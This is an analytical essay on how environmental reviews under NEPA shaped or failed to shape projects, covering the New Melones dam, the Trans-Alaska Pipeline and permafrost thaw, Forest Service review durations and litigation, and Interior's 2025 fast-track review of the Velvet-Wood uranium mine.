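California's Water Resources Control Board made the most direct challenge to the size of the reservoir, though it spent only a few months on the question. The Board had to decide whether to grant the Bureau rights to the river's water, and it held hearings from October to mid-December 1972. The Bureau's own figures, brought out at the hearings, showed that the Central Valley Project already had substantial unused water and could meet the expected growth in demand under its existing contracts for a long time without New Melones. In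 April 1973 the Board ruled that the Bureau could fill the reservoir to only about a quarter of its capacity, except during floods, until it could show a need for the rest that outweighed the damage upstream. This limit would have saved six and a half of the nine miles of rapids.

The federal government denied that a state could impose such limits, and the two sides were still in court when Randolph and Ortolano published their study. The Corps kept building the full-sized dam. Still, the Board had made more progress on the question of the dam's size in about six months than the Corps's reviewers had during the entire EIS process. The Board had its own decision to make, and the Bureau had to apply to it for the water.

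## The Trans-Alaska Pipeline

The Trans-Alaska Pipeline carries oil 800 miles from Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast, to the southern port of Valdez. The oil companies that proposed it in 1969 planned to bury most of it, but about 420 miles of the finished line stand above ground, mainly because hot oil in a buried pipe would have thawed the frozen soil around it. In a paper for the US Geological Survey, *Some Estimates of the Thermal Effects of a Heated Pipeline in Permafrost*, Arthur Lachenbruch (1970) calculated how severe the effects could be.

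The companies did not get final permission until late 1973. At New Melones, where the review came late in a long process, the environmental staff couldn't change the main design. In Alaska, a government scientist objected, several years of delay followed, and the design changed. The question is how much, if at all, the delay contributed to that change.

### From eight pages to six volumes

The Geological Survey is part of the Interior Department, which also decided whether the companies could cross federal land. The companies wanted a 54-foot right-of-way for the pipeline, extra construction space beside it, and a 200-foot strip for a haul road from the Yukon River to Prudhoe Bay. They would also need more than 12 million cubic yards of gravel from public land.

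In the spring of 1970, James Moorman, a lawyer for three conservation groups, asked the department for its statement on the pipeline's environmental effects. He received eight pages, according to *What environmentalists won by losing the pipeline battle*, a history of the dispute by the Alaskan broadcaster KTOO. EBSCO's *Alaskan Oil Pipeline Opens* dates the statement to 20 March and the lawsuit to within a week of it. Workers were already unloading pipe at Valdez.

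A federal district judge heard the case on 13 April and issued a preliminary injunction on 23 April. (The law reports print his findings under 28 April.) Hart (1970), in *Wilderness Society v. Hickel*, barred the department from permitting the haul road or the gravel for it. Before permitting any other part of the project, the department had to give the groups 14 days' notice so that they could challenge the permit. The order was thus narrower than the halt to the whole project that KTOO describes. Hart found that the department was ready to permit the road but had not finished the steps that NEPA required for the pipeline itself. He set the groups' bond at $100, to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proved wrong.

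The department published a 256-page draft EIS in January 1971, which many readers thought inadequate. According to Resources for the Future's *Environmental trade offs and other choices*, Rogers Morton, who had just replaced Walter Hickel as Secretary of the Interior, ordered a thorough restudy. An interagency task force prepared the final EIS, which the department published on 20 March 1972, exactly two years after the eight-page document. The appeals court counted six volumes, while PBS counts nine in its timeline, probably because it includes the economic studies.

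On 11 May Morton announced that he would grant the right-of-way, but he couldn't yet issue the permits because of the injunctions, according to that day's press release (Bureau of Indian Affairs, 1972). Resources for the Future gets the order wrong in saying that he issued the permit after the court had lifted its injunction. Hart (1972), in *Wilderness Society v. Morton*, found the EIS adequate and dissolved the injunction on 15 August. The companies, by then operating as Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, promised not to start new construction during the appeal.

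The pipeline's backers lost the appeal on 9 February 1973 because of a 1920 mineral leasing law, not the EIS. Wright (1973), in *Wilderness Society v. Morton*, held for the court that the law limited the companies to the width of the pipe plus 25 feet on either side, even during construction. Everyone agreed that the companies couldn't build a four-foot pipeline in a 54-foot strip. The court blocked the construction permit until Congress changed the law.

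Congress authorised the line in the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act, which President Nixon signed on 16 November 1973. The Act let officials issue the permits without further work under NEPA and left opponents only narrow grounds on which to sue.

### What hot oil does to frozen ground

The companies had at first discussed sending cold oil through the permafrost, which is ground that stays frozen all year. William Pecora, the director of the Geological Survey, explains in his foreword to Lachenbruch's paper that the plan changed when they announced a flow of up to two million barrels a day. The oil comes out of the ground warm, and the friction from pumping that much of it would keep it at about 150 to 180°F all the way to Valdez.

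When Lachenbruch started, nobody had made a scientifically valid estimate of how much ground the pipe would thaw. He assumed a pipe four feet wide with its centre eight feet down, at a constant 80°C (176°F). A colleague, Patrick Doherty, programmed the equation for the spread of heat, and they simulated twenty years of operation in several kinds of soil. In the simulations, the pipe thawed a cylinder of ground 20 to 30 feet across within a few years. After twenty years the thaw was 40 to 50 feet deep near the southern limit of permafrost and 35 to 40 feet deep in the colder north. The program treated the round pipe as square, which may have exaggerated these distances by about 10%, but that hardly affects the argument.

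Earlier discussions had relied on how much ground would eventually thaw if the pipe stayed hot forever. By that measure climate mattered most, because about ten times as much ground would thaw in the interior as near the Arctic coast. But the thaw would take around half a century to reach its full extent on the coast and thousands of years in the interior. Over the first twenty years the two regions would differ by only 10 or 20%, and soil moisture would make far more difference. Soil moisture was therefore a better guide than ground temperature to where engineers should bury the pipe.

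The obvious remedies wouldn't help much. Cooling the oil to 30°C would reduce the depth of thaw by only 30 or 40%, and insulating the pipe would mainly make the oil hotter.

Thawing is harmless in some ground but causes trouble in soil that contains excess ice. In ordinary wet soil, the grains rest on each other and water fills the gaps between them, which limits how much water the soil can hold. Frozen soil can hold much more because ice is solid and helps carry the weight. When the excess ice melts, the grains lose contact and the soil behaves like a liquid until the surplus water drains away.

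Whether the thawed soil stays liquid depends on how fast the ice melts compared with how fast the water escapes. Let v be the speed at which rising water can just hold the grains apart, and e the fraction of the ground that is excess water. The soil can stay liquid if the pipe thaws new ground faster than v/e. For soil with a permeability of one millionth of a centimetre per second, v is between 0.5 and 1 foot a year. If a tenth of the ground is excess water, the critical rate is 5 to 10 feet a year. Lachenbruch compared critical rates like these with the thaw rates from his simulation, which were accurate to within about 50% for the soils he considered.

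| Years of operation | Thawing beneath the pipe, feet per year |
|---|---|
| First year | 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.5 |

In this soil the danger passes after the first year. If the soil is ten times less permeable, the critical rate falls to between half a foot and one foot a year, and the ground could stay liquid for decades. Clays are usually even less permeable.

Liquefied ground can also flow, even on slopes that look flat. Mud with a strength below one pound per square foot would move on a slope of five feet per mile. Lachenbruch's extreme example was a five-mile stretch of liquefied ground that drops 25 feet per mile. The pipe could soon lie at the bottom of a 50-foot trench at the upper end, while about ten million cubic feet of mud, with the pipe in it, spread over the surface at the lower end. The southern part of the route also runs through an active earthquake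 zone, where a quake could liquefy loose, wet sand and silt around the pipe.

Even if nothing flows, the ground can sink unevenly and bend the pipe until it breaks. The worst places are probably ice wedges, vertical veins of ice that form over centuries as meltwater freezes in cracks. A pipeline might cross one every 50 or 100 feet. When a wedge melts, the pipe above it loses its support. As Lachenbruch understood the design, the pipe would reach the maximum stress its engineers allowed if about 60 feet of it were unsupported, or 30 feet if it also had to carry the soil above it. He calculated that, with typical wedges, a gap of more than 60 feet would occur about once a mile. Not every such gap would break the pipe, because the engineers' limit probably included a good margin of safety.

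Drilling would not reliably find these places in advance. Wedges lie under only 5 or 10% of the surface, so most boreholes miss them. Other changes in the soil could be just as damaging and too local to detect, even with a hole every 1,000 feet. *Settlement of a Pipeline on Thawing Permafrost*, a separate engineering report, similarly concludes that single boreholes give no information about how unevenly the ground will settle, so engineers need statistical estimates. Maintenance crews could also accidentally make things worse by draining a pond above the pipe, because the water might have been helping to hold the pipe up.

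Lachenbruch thought that thawing might well be harmless in most cases, and he didn't claim that the worst conditions existed anywhere on the route. Somebody would have to measure the ground to find out. He also allowed that the companies' engineers might already have solved the problems.

### From the Geological Survey to the permit

Lachenbruch's analysis went to Pecora, his director, who published it with a warning that burying a hot pipe in loose, icy sediment "could give us grave concern". The Survey printed the paper twice in 1970 and gave copies away. Lachenbruch had put the mathematics in appendices so that people without technical training could follow the rest. The Secretary of the Interior, who was Hickel until late 1970 and then Morton, had the final decision. Because the paper was public, neither secretary could treat the objection as an internal matter.

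Pecora had worried about icy sediments but not about hard rock or coarse, rocky terrain, which would support the pipe after thawing. By 1972 the department had drawn up technical conditions for building the line, called stipulations, that made nearly the same distinction. They allowed ordinary burial in solid bedrock, in sand and gravel that would stay stable when thawed, and in soil naturally free of permafrost. Sloan and Bredehoeft (1972), in *Some effects of a heated pipeline on ground-water flow in Alaska*, thought that the companies could avoid many of the water problems Lachenbruch had described by following these rules.

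Sloan and Bredehoeft, who also worked for the Survey, had by then moved on to a problem his paper did not cover. They used models to show that the warm trench would draw groundwater towards the pipe, especially in winter, and produce more and larger icings, sheets of ice that build up where groundwater reaches the surface and freezes.

Where the companies could not bury the pipe in the ordinary way, they mostly raised it on supports. When the pipeline opened in 1977, a little more than half of it was above ground. Raising that much of the pipe was a much larger change than the mitigation at New Melones. But the similarity between Pecora's warning and the stipulations doesn't prove that one caused the other, because any engineer with experience of permafrost might have set the same limit.

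### Whether the delay changed the design

The dates do support an argument for delay. In March 1970 the department had described the effects of an 800-mile pipeline in eight pages, and a month later it was ready to permit the road. Lachenbruch's paper explained the danger but could not show where it lay along the route. To find out, he wanted "an intensive program of field and laboratory measurements", which would take time over 800 miles. The two years before the final EIS gave government scientists time to study the ground and helped the department write conditions based on it. If the companies had started burying pipe in 1970, they might have found the dangerous stretches only when the pipe began to sink.

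But the scientists did not need all of the delay. Pecora says the detailed work behind the paper took about six months of concentrated effort. The paper gives only a year of publication, so it is unclear whether that work began before or after the injunction. If it began before, the Survey found the problem without the court's help. The stipulations already existed in 1972, so they did not result from most of the twenty months between the final EIS and the Act of Congress. During those months the lawyers were mainly arguing about the width of the right-of-way. The main principle was already settled, though the companies' engineers may have used the time to work out the details.

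Besides giving the department time, the injunction may have made the department less likely to recommend burying the pipe everywhere. Hart's findings don't mention permafrost, but by stopping the haul road, he kept the companies from building much before the department had finished its study. Unlike the Corps with its tunnel at New Melones, they had built little that tied them to one design. The pipe they had at Valdez could go on supports as easily as in a trench. The injunction also meant that the department would have to defend its EIS in front of a judge, and recommending burial everywhere would have been awkward when the plaintiffs could get a paper by the department's own scientist for free.

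A more serious rival explanation is that the companies' own engineers would have raised the line anyway. A fisheries biologist who asks for a smaller dam is asking the builder to give something up, whereas Lachenbruch was warning the builders that their pipeline might sink into the mud. They had a strong reason to listen even if the department had no power over them. He offered no engineering solutions, and the companies presumably deserve most of the credit for designing the supports. We can't tell whether they would have raised as much of the line without the stipulations. Elevating a pipe costs more than burying it in ordinary ground, and a company in a hurry might have accepted more risk.

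The department's power to refuse a right-of-way probably mattered more than the delay. Unlike Colonel Donovan at New Melones, the Secretary of the Interior had authority over the main design. He could forbid burying the pipe in icy ground and withhold the permit if the companies disagreed. The Survey had also started its study because the companies had applied for that permit, so the power to refuse it gave the scientists the chance to do the study as well as influence over the companies.

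However, the department already had this power when it produced the eight-page statement, and it also had Lachenbruch and decades of research on Alaskan permafrost. In March 1970 it lacked a detailed account of what the pipe would do to the ground, and perhaps the inclination to look for one. Hickel's intentions are not a safe basis for a conclusion, since he had not yet approved the pipeline itself and might still have insisted on changes. But some delay before construction seems to have been necessary for conditions as specific as those of 1972, though a shorter delay than the actual one would probably have been enough.

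### The route and the decision to build

The delay did not change the pipeline's route, which still ran from Prudhoe Bay to Valdez through the earthquake zone, and tankers still carried the oil onward by sea. Lachenbruch had mentioned changing the route as one possible remedy for bad ground, and the conservation groups had wanted the department to consider a pipeline through Canada.

The final EIS compared the two routes and found that neither had a distinct environmental advantage. The Canadian route would take an estimated two to six years longer, which became a critical argument against it. *Environmental impact analysis* (Brew, 1974), another Geological Survey paper, was more favourable to the routes through Alaska and Canada, which Brew thought would meet his environmental criteria. He thought the choice of Valdez showed how much weight the department, Congress and the president had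 given to developing the oil quickly.

The groups told the appeals court that the department should at least have waited until it knew more about the Canadian route. The government and the companies replied that this route had problems of its own, that information about other parts of it was lacking, and that waiting for more would be expensive. By then the department had spent two years on the EIS, and the effort to comply with NEPA had cost more than $9 million. In that time the department had learned a great deal about the ground under the companies' preferred route, but much less about the main alternative. Each month that passed also made a further delay of two to six years harder to accept.

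The review also did not seriously threaten the decision to build. In a statement that the Bureau of Indian Affairs also holds, Morton listed the questions he had considered. The first was whether developing the oil and sending it to the rest of the country was in the national interest, and he decided that it was. Scientists at the Survey could tell him what hot oil would do to frozen soil, but they had no comparable authority on how badly the country needed the oil. After the Act of 1973, the department could issue the permits without returning to either question under NEPA.

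## The Forest Service: environmental teams, deciding officers and the causes of delay

Most environmental reviews concern much smaller projects than the Alaska pipeline, on which scientists advised a cabinet secretary, and much less senior officials make the decisions. The US Forest Service, which manages 193 million acres of public land, produces more NEPA documents than any other federal agency. In 2006 nearly 8,000 of its employees worked on nearly 6,000 reviews, at a cost of $365 million. The agency is also one of the few that record dates for every level of review, which has allowed researchers to study how long its reviews take. They have also studied what its staff want from a review.

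### The team and the line officer

When the Forest Service wants to thin a stand of trees near a stream, for example, an interdisciplinary team of specialists, with a team leader, does the analysis. The team helps develop alternatives, predicts their effects and handles much of the contact with the public. A line officer, usually the district ranger or forest supervisor, then decides what to do. The team answers to that officer during the review. Regional coordinators and headquarters staff advise both the team and the officer. Some planners advise on certain reviews and sit on the teams for others.

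*The meaning of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Stern, Predmore and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of what these employees thought a review was for. In May 2008 the researchers invited 6,277 people to take the survey online, and 3,321 (53%) completed it. Respondents rated 11 possible purposes of a review and 18 possible measures of its success on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combined most of the success measures into four indexes using factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike. They then compared 1,948 team members with 355 line officers, 153 advisers and 392 people in mixed roles.

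| Measure of success | Team members | Line officers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and implementation (index) | 5.37 | 5.73 |
| Minimising environmental and social harm (index) | 5.28 | 5.09 |
| Satisfying the parties and avoiding litigation (index) | 4.14 | 3.84 |
| No litigation or appeals (single question) | 4.16 | 3.58 |

Of the four groups, line officers gave the most weight to efficient implementation and the least to minimising harm, while team members gave the most weight to minimising harm and avoiding litigation. These comparisons between groups don't show each group's own priorities. Team members ranked the absence of litigation 16th out of 18 measures, and line officers ranked full disclosure of the analysis above getting the project implemented.

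The differences are also small. The efficiency scores are about a third of a point apart, while answers within a group typically varied by around one and a half points. The gap looks larger when people had to pick up to three measures of success. More team members than line officers chose minimising environmental harm (38% compared with 24%), and fewer chose getting the project implemented (31% compared with 40%). In both groups, 13% chose finishing on time, so line officers seem to differ from their teams more over whether the project happens than over how quickly.

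Line officers were also more likely than team members to say that a main purpose of the review was to improve the final decision (33% against 26%), so it would be unfair to assume they only want the paperwork finished. Perhaps some specialists had stopped expecting their work to change decisions, but we can't establish that from the survey.

### Asking for more time

Stern and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the agency judges line officers. The officers' budgets depend on countable outputs, such as board feet of timber or miles of restored stream. One respondent wrote, "Targets (or money tied to targets) drive our Ranger's decision-making process."

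A hydrologist who wants another season of measurements is therefore asking the officer to deliver those outputs later. The delay hurts the officer, while the extra measurements may mostly benefit the fish. She could argue that a better study would keep the agency out of court, but the survey suggests that this would impress her colleagues more than him. She might do better to point out that the project can't go ahead if a judge blocks it.

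This is an inference, because the survey didn't ask about requests for time. The averages are so close that many teams must have officers who would agree to the extra season, which fits Serge Taylor's earlier finding that impact statements affected decisions. Some team members described officers who used the process to make better decisions, but another, with thirty years in the agency, had seen "only a handful" of them. The explanation based on targets also relies partly on five focus groups of advisory staff, who were mostly explaining other people's motives.

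Specialists have concerns besides time. One respondent warned that limiting their analysis, or pressing them towards a particular conclusion, was "very dangerous to the integrity of the process". Having specialists report to someone other than the deciding officer could make them more independent, but may also leave them less involved in the decision. Shapiro (2017) examined this trade-off by interviewing 16 practitioners in each of two fields of analysis.

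Forest Service teams are close to the decision but not very independent. The wildlife officials at New Melones had nearly the opposite problem. They could ask for whatever they thought the river needed, but the Corps could ignore some of it. Extra months don't solve either problem, because a specialist who is afraid to contradict her officer may still be afraid in the second year, and an outsider may spend that year on a report that arrives after the officer has decided.

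### How long Forest Service reviews take

*Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, 2022) analysed 41,194 decisions that the Forest Service completed between 2004 and 2020. It measured the time from the start of a project's review to when the decision was signed. The Forest Service paid for part of the research but had no editorial control over it.

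| Type of review | Decisions | Fastest quarter, up to | Median | Slowest quarter, at least | Slowest 5%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 33,443 | 54 days | 112 days | 245 days | 714 days |
| Environmental assessment | 6,881 | 235 days | 445 days | 779 days | 1,765 days |
| Environmental impact statement | 870 | 595 days | 1,007 days | 1,585 days | 3,020 days |

The database leaves out the most routine exclusions, which need no written decision. The researchers also dropped projects that the agency had cancelled or not yet finished, so their data, like the government-wide statistics, omit any review that persuaded an officer to abandon a project.

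More detailed reviews generally take longer, but there is a lot of overlap. About 11% of categorical exclusions took longer than the median environmental assessment, and 13% of impact statements took less time than that. Some projects would therefore still be slow if they were moved to a lighter type of review to speed up decisions.

Ruple and colleagues built a regression model to find out what predicted the length of a review. Such a model estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The factors were the type of review, the year it began, the Forest Service region and 43 kinds of activity, such as selling timber or building trails. They left out reviews that began after 2016, because many of the slow ones would still have been unfinished in 2020. After further checks, 33,283 decisions remained. They modelled the logarithm of the elapsed time so that a few reviews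 lasting many years would not dominate the results.

Together, these factors explained 25% of the variation in length. The type of review alone explained 20%. According to the model, switching an otherwise identical project from a categorical exclusion to an assessment would have made the review 226% longer in 2004 and 338% longer in 2016. Switching from an assessment to an impact statement would have added less, an estimated 21% in 2004, 117% in 2010 and 27% in 2016.

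Reviews were especially long for three activities. Writing or revising a forest plan, which sets out how the agency will manage a whole forest for 15 to 20 years, added 97% to the predicted time. Oil projects added 88%, and land exchanges, in which the agency trades forest land for land it prefers, added 76%.

The regression can't show that many delays come from outside the NEPA process, although Ruple and colleagues take the unexplained 75% as a sign that they do. The unexplained part contains everything the database doesn't record, including how many people objected and how difficult the analysis was. A review could take six months longer because of a complicated landslide problem or because a hydrologist's post was vacant, and the regression wouldn't show which. Their stronger evidence is that review length varied between regions even after they allowed for the kinds of projects. Every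 region follows the same law, so something else must account for that difference.

### Budgets, staff, other laws and applicants

Ruple and colleagues looked for the causes of delay in government audits, legal research and accounts from industry and the agency's partners. Staffing comes up repeatedly in these sources. Between 1998 and 2015, the number of Forest Service employees outside firefighting fell from more than 17,500 to around 10,000, while the number in firefighting rose from about 5,000 to more than 11,000. Wildfire also took up more than half of the agency's discretionary budget in the years before 2019. When the agency sends specialists to a fire or moves them to another job, their reviews slow down. Some teams also lack specialists they need.

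Land exchanges can take a long time even when they need little analysis. The model covered 236 projects involving land exchanges. The agency handled 93 of them as categorical exclusions, and 35 of those took longer than the median environmental assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had looked at land exchanges by the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management. Both agencies blamed delays on a shortage of staff and qualified appraisers, and staff had to put more urgent work first.

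A forest plan also has to satisfy the National Forest Management Act, which has its own requirements for scientific analysis and public comment, as well as laws on endangered species and historic sites. The agency often uses the NEPA review to coordinate all of this work, so the review's start and end dates cover work that NEPA itself doesn't require. The laws overlap in court as well. A twenty-year study of Forest Service litigation included 112 cases that the agency lost after opponents invoked both NEPA and the forest management law. In about two-thirds of them, the judge found that the agency had broken a law other than NEPA, so it would have lost even without the NEPA claim.

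Ruple and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of habitat protections for endangered species. The government finished those that went through NEPA an average of 93 days sooner than those that didn't. This doesn't prove that NEPA speeds anything up, but it gives reason to doubt that removing the review would remove the delay.

Three-quarters of the 64 oil projects took less than a year, but five of the 50 handled as categorical exclusions took more than 1,000 days. These slow exclusions are a little odd because they concerned permits to drill, which come after the agency has reviewed the land at least twice, once when it wrote the forest plan and again when it leased the site. By then there should be relatively little left to study.

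Some of the delay may come from the companies. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages the oil and gas under national forests, separately records how long it spends reviewing a drilling application and how long it waits for the applicant to send information. In nine of the ten years with published figures, it spent longer waiting than reviewing, and in some years almost twice as long. At that ratio, if an application took 300 days, the Bureau spent little more than 100 of them reviewing it.

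A company may be in no hurry to reply because oil prices have fallen or a drilling rig is busy elsewhere, and some companies want a permit mainly to make themselves more valuable. Companies had left unused almost half of the permits that the Bureau approved in fiscal years 2014 to 2019. A company can also have its lease suspended, which may stop work on an application while the days continue to count. Nobody can tell how many of the slow Forest Service exclusions involved a suspended lease, because the two agencies' databases don't connect.

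### Analysis and waiting

The Forest Service has no similar breakdown of time for its own reviews, so the 1,007-day median for an impact statement can't be divided into time spent working and time spent waiting. It also matters to the staff who is waiting for whom.

If an applicant takes six months to answer a letter, a biologist on the team may get another spring to count nesting birds, provided she has the budget and her supervisor hasn't given her other work. If the agency instead sends her to a fire for those six months, the review gets longer but she gets no more time to study the birds. She could even get less, because the deciding officer will probably be more impatient when she returns from the fire. Both delays look identical in the database.

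A shorter review therefore doesn't always mean less analysis. If the Forest Service filled its vacant posts, it could finish sooner and give its specialists more time with each project. A deadline on the total time might instead lead the team to cut analysis, because it can't make the oil company answer faster or prevent forest fires. Ruple and colleagues recommend that the government increase agency staffing and make funding more stable before it reduces the level of analysis, and on this evidence they are probably right.

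### Do longer reviews keep agencies out of court?

Lawsuits offer another way to judge whether time improves reviews. If rushed teams do worse work, their agencies should be sued more often. The evidence in *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays* (Rossetti, 2021), a paper for the R Street Institute, seems to fit. The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.7 years to prepare an impact statement between 2010 and 2018, more than twice the Forest Service's usual time. Rossetti says that opponents were 0.3 times as likely to sue the highway agency as other agencies, and 1.4 times as likely to sue the Forest Service. He describes this as a correlation between preparation time and "court victories", but the figures measure how likely agencies were to be sued, not whether they won.

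He took them from *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020), which reviewed summaries of 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013. The paper did find that agencies that spent less time on their reviews were sued at a higher rate. It also cites an earlier calculation that the highway agency faced only 30% of the lawsuits expected from its share of all impact statements. The Corps of Engineers, which had attracted many of the early NEPA cases, faced 50% of its expected number. Rossetti's 0.3 is probably the same kind of ratio, so it would compare an agency with its expected share of lawsuits rather than with a typical agency.

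Ruple and Race estimate that only one NEPA decision in 450 ends up in court, although about 95% of the decisions in that calculation are categorical exclusions, and few people would sue over most of those. They conclude that litigation is not a heavy burden. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro NEPA Studies* accepts their data but argues that it generally supports the case for making permits easier to get.

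The link between speed and lawsuits could also be explained by differences in what agencies do. The Forest Service has to divide the same land among loggers, hikers, endangered species and others, and the losing side can sue. Ruple and Race give this as a reason its decisions attract so many challenges. Highways have opponents too, but they involve a different mix of people and laws. Environmental groups might still sue over timber sales even if the Forest Service took 6.7 years over each one.

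More recent cases also suggest that the type of project matters. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 NEPA cases that reached the appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. In *The Breakthrough Institute NEPA Litigation Report* (2024), a forest policy blogger remarked that the Forest Service's vegetation projects featured prominently among them. These projects alter the plants and trees in a forest, so its different users are likely to disagree about them.

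Ruple seems to have become more cautious about the link. In the later paper on decision times, he and his colleagues say it is unclear whether the Forest Service's speed makes lawsuits more likely or whether other factors explain the difference.

Fear of lawsuits can also lengthen a review. Ruple and colleagues quote an oil and gas lawyer who had often seen the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management delay decisions to "bulletproof" their documents. That should make frequently sued agencies slower, but the pattern between agencies is the opposite. Fear of lawsuits could still be causing delay, because a comparison of agency averages would show only the net effect of all the causes.

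Even if extra time did reduce lawsuits, it might do so by improving the document without changing the decision, since a thorough account of a harmful project can satisfy a court. Rossetti notes that the government is more likely to lose cases about whether an impact statement is adequate than cases about questions such as who is entitled to sue. This supports his worry that courts will send hurried documents back for more work, but it doesn't show whether the officer would have chosen a different alternative with more time.

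A fairer test would compare similar Forest Service projects, such as timber sales of about the same size in the same region, and check what changed between the team's first proposal and the officer's decision. Counting lawsuits alone would still be misleading, because a controversial timber sale is likely both to take longer and to end up in court. Even within a single agency, the longest reviews might well be the ones with the most lawsuits.

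## The Interior Department's 14-day and 28-day reviews

In April 2025 the Interior Department gave itself two to four weeks to review some energy projects. It had once spent two years on the impact statement for the Alaska pipeline. At the new pace, it could write two impact statements, one after the other, in the 56 days that typically separate OpenAI's main models. The first project it approved this way was a uranium mine in Utah, and the documents show fairly clearly what the specialists did during the review and what they left for later.

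### The emergency procedures

President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. Interior's NEPA regulations allow "alternative arrangements" for urgent action in an emergency, and on 23 April the department adopted such arrangements for energy projects. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025) answered the department's request for consultation the same day and authorised the arrangements. Interior did not ask for public comment on them, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

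The Department of the Interior's *Alternative Arrangements for Compliance with the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) covers projects that produce, transport or refine oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals. A company has to request the emergency procedure in writing and can do so for a review already under way. Solar and wind projects don't qualify because the president's declaration does not list them, the Department of the Interior (2025) explains in a set of questions and answers.

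If staff expect no significant effects, they have about 14 days from receiving a complete application to write an environmental assessment and the finding of no significant impact that closes the review. If they expect significant effects, they have about 28 days from the notice of intent to write an EIS. The Department of the Interior (2025) said that environmental assessments usually take up to one year and EISs about two years.

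| | Usual practice | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | up to a year | about 14 days |
| Public comment on an assessment | sometimes | none required |
| Environmental impact statement | about two years | about 28 days |
| Draft EIS | yes | none required |
| Public comment on an EIS | generally 45 days, on the draft | about 10 days, after the notice of intent |

The 45-day figure comes from E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month*. The public loses more than commenting time, because people who comment on a draft can check the analysis for mistakes, while people who comment after a notice of intent can only say what they think the analysis should cover.

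The department also shortened its work under two other laws. Tribes and historic preservation officers get seven days to comment on a project. For endangered species, the agency notifies the Fish and Wildlife Service and can then go ahead with the project, completing the full consultation after the emergency ends.

Only an assistant secretary or a more senior official can accept a project for the emergency procedure or approve the project. Specialists in a field office therefore write the analysis for an official several levels above them, whereas a Forest Service team usually works for the ranger who makes the decision.

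Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* (2025) argues that the arrangements let projects "all but bypass NEPA requirements". This seems a fair description of the public's role, but it is less accurate for staff, who still have to write a review.

### What existed before the review of Velvet-Wood

The Velvet mine is in Lisbon Valley, in south-eastern Utah, mostly under land that Interior's Bureau of Land Management manages. It last produced ore in 1984. Anfield Energy, a Canadian company, wanted to reopen it and tunnel to Wood, a neighbouring unmined deposit. The Bureau's *Velvet-Wood Mine Plan of Operations Modification* (2025) contains both the assessment and the decision, and is the source for all but the first of these dates.

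| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Anfield submits a plan to Utah and the Bureau |
| August 2024 | Bureau staff record springs at the site |
| 28 April 2025 | Anfield requests the emergency procedure; the Bureau briefs its specialists |
| 1 May | Bureau staff visit the mine |
| 12 May | Interior accepts the request and lists the project publicly |
| 13 May | The Bureau writes to tribes, preservation officers and the Fish and Wildlife Service |
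| 23 May | Interior approves the mine |

San Juan Record's *Velvet-Wood mine application approved* counts 11 days from Interior's announcement to its approval of the mine. The specialists had at least 25 days because they started two weeks before the official period began. Their review time was therefore longer than the official period, whereas at New Melones the time to review the reservoir's size was far shorter than the planning process.

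Some of the reviewers may have had a year to look at Anfield's plan. CIM Magazine (2025) dates the company's first submission to May 2024, while the Bureau dates the plan to April 2025, presumably because the company filed a revised version. It is unclear how much work the Bureau did on the earlier plan, but someone visited the springs in August 2024.

The staff also had earlier approvals and surveys to work from. The Bureau had approved a plan for the mine in 1981 and an amendment in 1988. Utah had already issued an air permit, a water right and a permit to discharge treated water. A consultant had surveyed the wildlife in 2023, and another had measured radiation around the old workings. Of the 28 acres that the new plan would disturb, 25 had been disturbed before. This evidence supports the claim by Anfield's chief executive, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Fast-tracked US uranium project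 receives federal approval*, that the mine was "well-suited for an accelerated review".

### What the specialists examined

The Bureau lists 18 people who prepared the assessment, including a hydrologist, a wildlife biologist, a botanist and a palaeontologist. They analysed four subjects in detail (the supply of uranium and vanadium, air quality, water, and endangered fish) and covered the rest briefly in an appendix. Some did new fieldwork, such as a two-day surface survey for fossils at the start of May.

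Nobody had calculated the dust and exhaust from the mine's vehicles, so the Bureau took figures from its 2017 assessment of another uranium mine in the county and multiplied them by 3.6 to allow for Velvet-Wood's higher output. That is a reasonable way to get a rough estimate. However, the air quality section puts nitrogen oxides from underground sources at 175.3 tons a year, which is more than the 167.45 tons it gives for the whole project. It also names a different company, Energy Fuels, as the one that will control the dust, and the last page still has "[Title] [Month Year]" at the top. These errors don't prove that the conclusions are wrong, but a reader of a draft would probably have caught them.

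Groundwater is a more serious gap. The old workings have flooded since 1984, and Anfield has to pump them out and keep pumping for as long as it mines, which lowers the water level in the surrounding rock. Hydrologists usually predict the size of the drop by pumping a test well and watching how the level responds. Nobody had done this at Velvet-Wood, and the Bureau concluded that the amount and extent of the drop "cannot be estimated at this time".

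The Bureau still expected the nearby springs to be safe. They draw on a higher layer of rock, which a band of mudstone appears to separate from the layer Anfield would pump. There are no other wells close by for the pumping to affect. The geological argument is plausible, but the way to check it is with a pump test.

The mine would also use about 20 acre-feet of water a year from rock that probably drains into the Colorado River, where four protected species of fish live. The Fish and Wildlife Service treats any such loss of water as likely to harm the fish, though in 1997 it stopped charging a fee for losses under 100 acre-feet. The Service answered the Bureau's memo the same day and agreed that the Bureau had applied appropriate measures. It can't have done much new analysis in that time, although such a small amount of water may not have needed much.

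### Comments, and what changed in the plan

Interior did not ask the public for comments and was not required to. Staff met representatives of five tribes, who raised concerns about water, uranium contamination, the trucks that would carry ore, and the emergency procedures themselves. Three tribes also sent written comments. The state preservation officer agreed with the Bureau's findings.

Two conservation groups, the Grand Canyon Trust and the Wilderness Society, sent comments anyway on 22 May, the day before the approval. According to the decision record, the Bureau and the department considered the comments, but they had little time to do so. The electronic file of the assessment is also dated 22 May.

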